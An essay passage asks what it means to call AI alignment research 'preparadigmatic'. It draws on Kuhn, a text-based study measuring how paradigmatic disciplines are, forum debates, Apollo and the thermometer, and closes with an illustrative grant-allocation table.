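In a related reply to *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities*, a commenter tried to derive a high probability of doom from uncertainty alone. The commenter argued that someone who is maximally uncertain about the future should expect the atoms in the solar system to end up in a random arrangement, and that most arrangements are worthless to people, but admitted that this was an oversimplification. Another commenter pointed out that counting the ways things could go wrong doesn't show how likely they are, because all of them together could still have a tiny probability. That objection seems right, and it also applies to anyone who argues for doom just by listing many routes to it.

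The most useful reply was about what counts as a very high probability. In Bayesian reasoning, people update their beliefs by the rule

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

where the strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it would be if the belief were true than if it were false. To go from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 90% (9 to 1), a person needs evidence of strength 81. To go from 0.01% (1 to 9,999) to 1% (1 to 99), they need evidence of strength 101. So it takes slightly more evidence to start taking an outlandish idea seriously than to move from doubting a plausible idea to believing it.

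shminux accepted that anything from 10% to 90% is reasonable in a preparadigmatic field, and objected only to greater confidence. This makes the argument much less useful for choosing research, because it allows both a mild worrier and someone who expects catastrophe. It may not rule out many people either. One commenter guessed that only a minority in a poll would put the chance of doom above 99%.

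The state of a scientific field doesn't affect what AI will do, but it does affect how much people should trust their reasoning about it. Another commenter went too far in arguing that the right probability of extinction has nothing to do with the state of the field, since a high estimate is correct if most futures lead to extinction. In the same discussion, for example, a commenter predicted that GPT-5 would bring smaller improvements than its predecessor had, and that language models, even with added tools, would not gain the mathematical and strategic reasoning needed to threaten humanity's existence. Language models now do research-level mathematics. shminux had called the prediction possible but was much less sure of it.

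One participant preferred conditional forecasts, such as what will happen if companies carry on as usual, because decision-makers need to compare the results of different policies. A funder could use these forecasts without settling on an overall probability of extinction.

### Sociologists who wanted a paradigm

Another argument is that mature sciences have paradigms, so an immature field should establish one. Sociologists met this argument long before alignment researchers did. According to *Thomas S. Kuhn as Sociologist of Knowledge*, many of them responded to Kuhn, or could have, by saying that sociology had to have a paradigm even if they didn't accept his whole account. Citing Herminio Martins, the article adds that this reasoning could justify promoting formal and quantitative methods, excluding "soft" data, discouraging philosophical controversy, and playing up Émile Durkheim's *Suicide*,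 a classic 1897 study of suicide rates, as a model for the whole field.

The meaning of "paradigm" changes halfway through this argument. Its premise is about achievements that won over rival schools, but most of its recommendations would impose common methods on researchers who haven't been persuaded. The electricians stopped arguing about fundamentals because they had a theory they wanted to use. If sociologists had stopped arguing because journals no longer printed the arguments, they would have looked more like physicists without having anything like Franklin's theory. Promoting *Suicide* is closer to what Kuhn had in mind, but the book would become an exemplar only if sociologists from other schools used it as a model for solving their own problems.

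One speaker in the LessWrong dialogue *Conversation about paradigms, intellectual progress* used to want an alignment paradigm for a similar reason. The other speaker doubted that anyone could aim for a *good* paradigm, at least from the top down. This speaker thought paradigms come from individuals' decisions about what to work on, then spread through journals, conferences, friendships and hierarchies. The first speaker agreed that aiming for a good paradigm was difficult but thought people could improve those channels.

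A commenter on the dialogue gave more specific advice for creating a new paradigm. People should state the old paradigm's assumptions explicitly, which often shows where they might fail. They also need a space of their own and disagreements coherent enough to explain to outsiders, because critics who each want a different direction never reach critical mass. This advice is sensible for people in the fifth situation, who share a paradigm and dislike it. It would help much less in a field of competing schools, which has no common assumptions to state.

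### Does Kuhn's pattern hold generally?

Thomas Kwa thinks LessWrong has overrated the idea of preparadigmatic science. He gave five reasons in the comments on *My number 1 epistemology book recommendation*, a post about Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature*. One is that words like "preparadigmatic" often cause misunderstanding. Another is that Kuhn's ideas aren't universally accepted and have no clear empirical support apart from the case studies in his book. Kwa said he could change his mind if someone defined "paradigm" and "normal science" in a measurable way and used data since the 1960s to support or improve Kuhn's theory.

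Sociologists of science have tried to measure how paradigmatic different fields are. Evans, Gomez and McFarland (2016) review these attempts in *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text* and judge that most went poorly. In 1970 Derek de Solla Price measured how quickly citations go out of date, and his results seemed to match the usual ranking of fields from "hard" to "soft". Later researchers showed that he had instead measured how fast each field's literature was growing. In 1983 Stephen Cole found agreement in undergraduate textbooks, but in new research he found few differences between fields at opposite ends of the ranking. This counts against the view that a paradigm makes researchers agree about new work.

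Two other measures did better. Researchers in fields near the hard end write shorter dissertations and fill more of their journal pages with graphs, supposedly because people who agree on the fundamentals can leave them out or summarize them in a graph. But neither measure shows how quickly a field makes discoveries.

Evans and colleagues used the titles and abstracts of 167,959 articles, a 5% random sample from eight disciplines between 1991 and 2011. Their first measure is of consensus:

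consensus = 1 − H / log V

V is the number of different words in a discipline's articles, and H is their entropy, which measures how evenly the articles use those words. If every word were equally common, H would equal log V and the consensus score would be 0. The score rises as a few words become dominant. The assumption is that people who share theories and methods keep using the same terms.

The other two measures compare the words in each three-year period with those in the period before. *Stability* takes account of how often people use each word, so it is high if the most prominent words stay the same. *Rapid discovery* ignores how often a word appears:

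rapid discovery = 1 − S / √(V₁V₂)

V₁ and V₂ are the numbers of distinct words used in the first and second periods, and S is the number used in both. A field scores highly if many of its words appear in only one period. Evans and colleagues expected a paradigmatic field's common terms to stay stable and its rarer terms to change quickly.

On average, the natural sciences scored higher than the social sciences on consensus, stability and rapid discovery. The order for consensus matched the usual ranking, with sociology and political science at the bottom. Stability was highest in physics, followed by chemistry, mathematics and economics, and it was closely related to consensus (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). Rapid discovery was less closely related to consensus (R² = 0.69). It was highest in chemistry, and economists and psychologists changed their vocabulary less than sociologists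 and political scientists did.

These results show that academic fields differ in ways that roughly match their reputations, but not that Kuhn was right about how a field matures. The study compares already well-established disciplines over about 20 years and doesn't follow any of them through the arrival of a first paradigm. It also uses reputation as its main check, so it can't test whether the reputations are deserved.

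Evans and colleagues note that a word such as "culture" can mean different things to different people. They got similar results with pairs of words, which partly answers that worry. The difference in sample size may be a bigger problem. In the last period, they had 983,417 words from physics and only 58,416 from sociology. A longer text keeps adding rare words, which raises log V faster than H, so physics would probably get a higher consensus score even if physicists agreed no more than sociologists. Broader samples gave similar results, but sample size could still account for part of the difference in scores.

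The study also can't show whether consensus causes rapid discovery. Kuhn thought that consensus makes such discovery possible. Evans and colleagues contrast this with the sociologist Randall Collins's view that each encourages the other and that both grew out of research technology. In Collins's account, new instruments kept revealing new phenomena, so scientists earned more credit for finding the next one than for disputing the last. In alignment, a follower of Kuhn would look for an achievement that could unite the schools, while a follower of Collins might fund better tools for experimenting on AI models and expect agreement to come later.

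Evans and colleagues say their measures are easy to apply to internet text, so someone could try them on alignment forums. The scores would need careful reading, because the names of AI models go in and out of use quickly, which would look like rapid discovery, and a community with a lot of shared jargon would seem to have a consensus even if its members disagreed about everything important. Evans and colleagues also suggest that a field may have changed paradigms if its writing is concentrated on a few words in two successive periods, but the words are different. That could help distinguish a field like Sharkey's, with its successive waves, from one in which schools have always used different words.

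### From how scientists behave to how they should

Even if Kuhn's pattern holds generally, it is still a description, and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend asked whether Kuhn also meant it as advice. In his 1970 reply to Popper, Feyerabend and others, Kuhn answered that people should read his remarks as both. He argued that scientists behave in certain ways and that this behaviour serves essential functions. If nothing else would serve those functions, he concluded, scientists who want to improve scientific knowledge should go on behaving roughly as they do.

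In the Postscript, Kuhn admits that this is partly circular. His theory implies that scientists should behave in certain ways, and he counts the fact that successful scientists behave in those ways as evidence for the theory. He doesn't think the circle is vicious, because the theory also helped him explore scientific behaviour beyond his original observations. He comes nearest to answering a complaint like Kwa's here, when he says he trusts the theory because it makes sense of a lot of behaviour that older accounts treated as aberrant or irrelevant.

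That counts in the theory's favour, but it is a weak test. Kuhn says he emphasises a kind of behaviour because it fits a theory of scientific knowledge, not just because it is common. Examples chosen on that basis can't give the theory much independent support.

Kuhn's argument also offers little guidance to people without a shared paradigm. He starts from what makes successful sciences work and advises their members to keep habits that serve a purpose. This can explain why physicists shouldn't keep reopening the foundations of mechanics, but it doesn't follow that alignment researchers should stop discussing foundations, since they may have none good enough to take for granted.

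Kuhn insists that explaining why an enterprise works is not the same as approving or disapproving of it. The proviso about improving scientific knowledge also matters, because alignment researchers want knowledge mostly as a means of making AI safe, and the two aims sometimes conflict. A researcher might learn a great deal from building a dangerous system and still have good reason not to build it.

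### Apollo and the thermometer

Kwa thinks alignment differs from the fields Kuhn mostly wrote about because it aims to produce a particular artefact, a superintelligence that is good for humanity. Physicists without a shared frame can disagree completely about what counts as progress or as an explanation. Kwa thinks safety researchers agree much more about their goals but are confused about how to reach them. He therefore considers case studies of complex engineering, such as the Apollo programme, a neglected guide.

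Kwa has another reason, which is that he expects theories of agents to resemble biology. Researchers may come to understand AI agents at a high level, well enough to communicate, without knowing the exact mechanisms. They would still be unable to produce the properties they want, and Kwa expects more of the work to come at this later stage. Someone who agrees would worry less about finding the right paradigm.

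The comparison with Apollo is most convincing for people who share a specific goal. In 1961 President Kennedy committed to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade, and anyone could tell whether that had happened. "Good for humanity" is much harder to check. People who use the word "alignment" also have different goals, as Jha and colleagues showed with their three ideals. When Brazilek and colleagues launched their polls, many people they had talked to had very different intuitions even about where the alignment community stood on the issues. Kwa's premise holds best among people who mainly want to prevent a takeover.

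Kuhn writes that when a scientific group first accepts a single paradigm, it usually also founds specialist journals and societies and claims a place in the curriculum. He exempts medicine, technology and law because they exist mainly to meet an external social need. Alignment fits that description too, so this exemption may seem to support Kwa.

But Kuhn's remark is a narrow one, in brackets, about journals, societies and teaching. He doesn't say there that doctors and engineers have no paradigms, or that their fields develop without competing schools. Even for the sciences, he links these institutions to a first paradigm only from about a century and a half before he wrote until shortly before he wrote, when having a journal and a society became prestigious in itself. For alignment, it follows only that the field's conferences and courses are poor evidence that it has acquired a paradigm.

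Kuhn was also puzzled by readers who liked his book because it seemed to apply to many other fields, though he didn't want to discourage them. He said he had borrowed the pattern of stable traditions separated by sudden breaks from historians of literature, music, the arts and politics. So finding schools and revolutions in alignment would not show that it develops as physics did. Kuhn thought science was special for other reasons, such as its relative lack of competing schools once it matures, and he called for studies comparing scientific communities with those in other fields.

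One reply to Kwa is that a field may need new concepts before it can build anything. Apollo's engineers had enormous problems to solve, but they could calculate a path to the Moon using Newtonian mechanics. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory for predicting what a superintelligence will do.

Early work on temperature is a closer precedent. *On Inventing Temperature and the realness of properties* explains why the first thermometers were hard to make. To know that a thermometer works, people seem to need either another working thermometer to compare it with or a good scientific understanding of temperature, which is hard to get without thermometers.

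A natural way to calibrate thermometers was to use a "fixed point", something that always happens at the same temperature, such as water boiling. But without a thermometer, it was hard to know that the temperature was always the same. Boiling also has several phases, over which the temperature can vary.

According to *My number 1 epistemology book recommendation*, the people who solved this problem began with imperfect answers, corrected them, and repaired the foundations as they went. They developed the instrument and the concept of temperature together, and ended up with a reasonably reliable instrument and a clearer concept. So the reply to Kwa is right that building can require new concepts, but wrong if it means the concepts have to be finished first. An alignment team could similarly start with a crude test for deception, find that it lumps together several kinds of behaviour, and revise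 both the test and the definition.

Until recently, Kwa says, there were no artificial agents to study, so researchers couldn't start developing theories that make testable predictions. He expects the idea of preparadigmatic science to become more useful as researchers learn to measure qualities such as agency and misalignment and to improve on their first attempts.

One reader of the post thought temperature was an unusually easy case, because objects left together end up equally warm, so almost anything can serve as a thermometer. The reader thought measuring something in a neural network was very different. The post's author replied that the real history was much messier than this suggests, but also conceded in the post that physics has regularities that most human endeavours lack. This matters for alignment because the people who measured temperature were lucky that there was a single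 quantity to find, and the benchmark results of Domingues and colleagues suggest that "misalignment" may not be one.

### Ten grants

Suppose a funder can make ten equal grants and has good applications of every kind. An adviser says that alignment is preparadigmatic and should be funded accordingly, but doesn't explain further. The funder still faces Shai's question about what anyone should do differently. The numbers below are invented to show how much the answer depends on what the adviser meant.

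| What the adviser meant | How the funder might divide the grants |
| --- | --- |
| No agreed problem | 3 for clarifying rival definitions, 7 for work on different versions of the problem |
| No shared methods or standards | 3 for having rival schools judge the same work, 7 for projects chosen by reviewers with different tastes |
| No shared model achievement | 6 for experiments that could impress a rival school, 2 for sharing data and code, 2 for long shots that only one school believes in |
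| No unifying theory | 4 for competing theories, 6 for experiments, some of them repeating known findings on new kinds of model |
| No adequate paradigm | 7 for replacing an assumption that keeps failing, 3 for continuing the old approach |

An application to prove a theorem about agents has a good chance if the adviser meant that there is no unifying theory. If the adviser meant that there is no shared achievement, the funder should first ask whether anyone outside agent foundations would use the theorem, and treat the application as a long shot if not. An application to train a better sparse autoencoder might do well under the second meaning, if reviewers like it. Under the fifth meaning, it would compete for one of the three grants for the old approach.

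The last row applies if the adviser thinks the paradigm keeps failing. If the adviser thinks instead that it solves the wrong problems, the seven grants should go to the neglected problems.

The funder also needs to know how much time there is and what other funders already pay for, and the word covers neither. A funder who expected dangerous systems within two years might cut the grants for theory, even if the adviser had used the word to mean that the field lacks a theory.

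The funder could hedge by estimating how likely each meaning is and dividing the grants in proportion. Kuhn considered a similar scheme for science, which would calculate a probability for each competing theory and assign that fraction of the profession to work on it. He offered it as a *reductio ad absurdum*, since differences in scientists' judgment already spread the risk. The funder could rely on such differences by asking five people with different views of the field to award two grants each. Asking the adviser what is missing would be cheaper than either approach.
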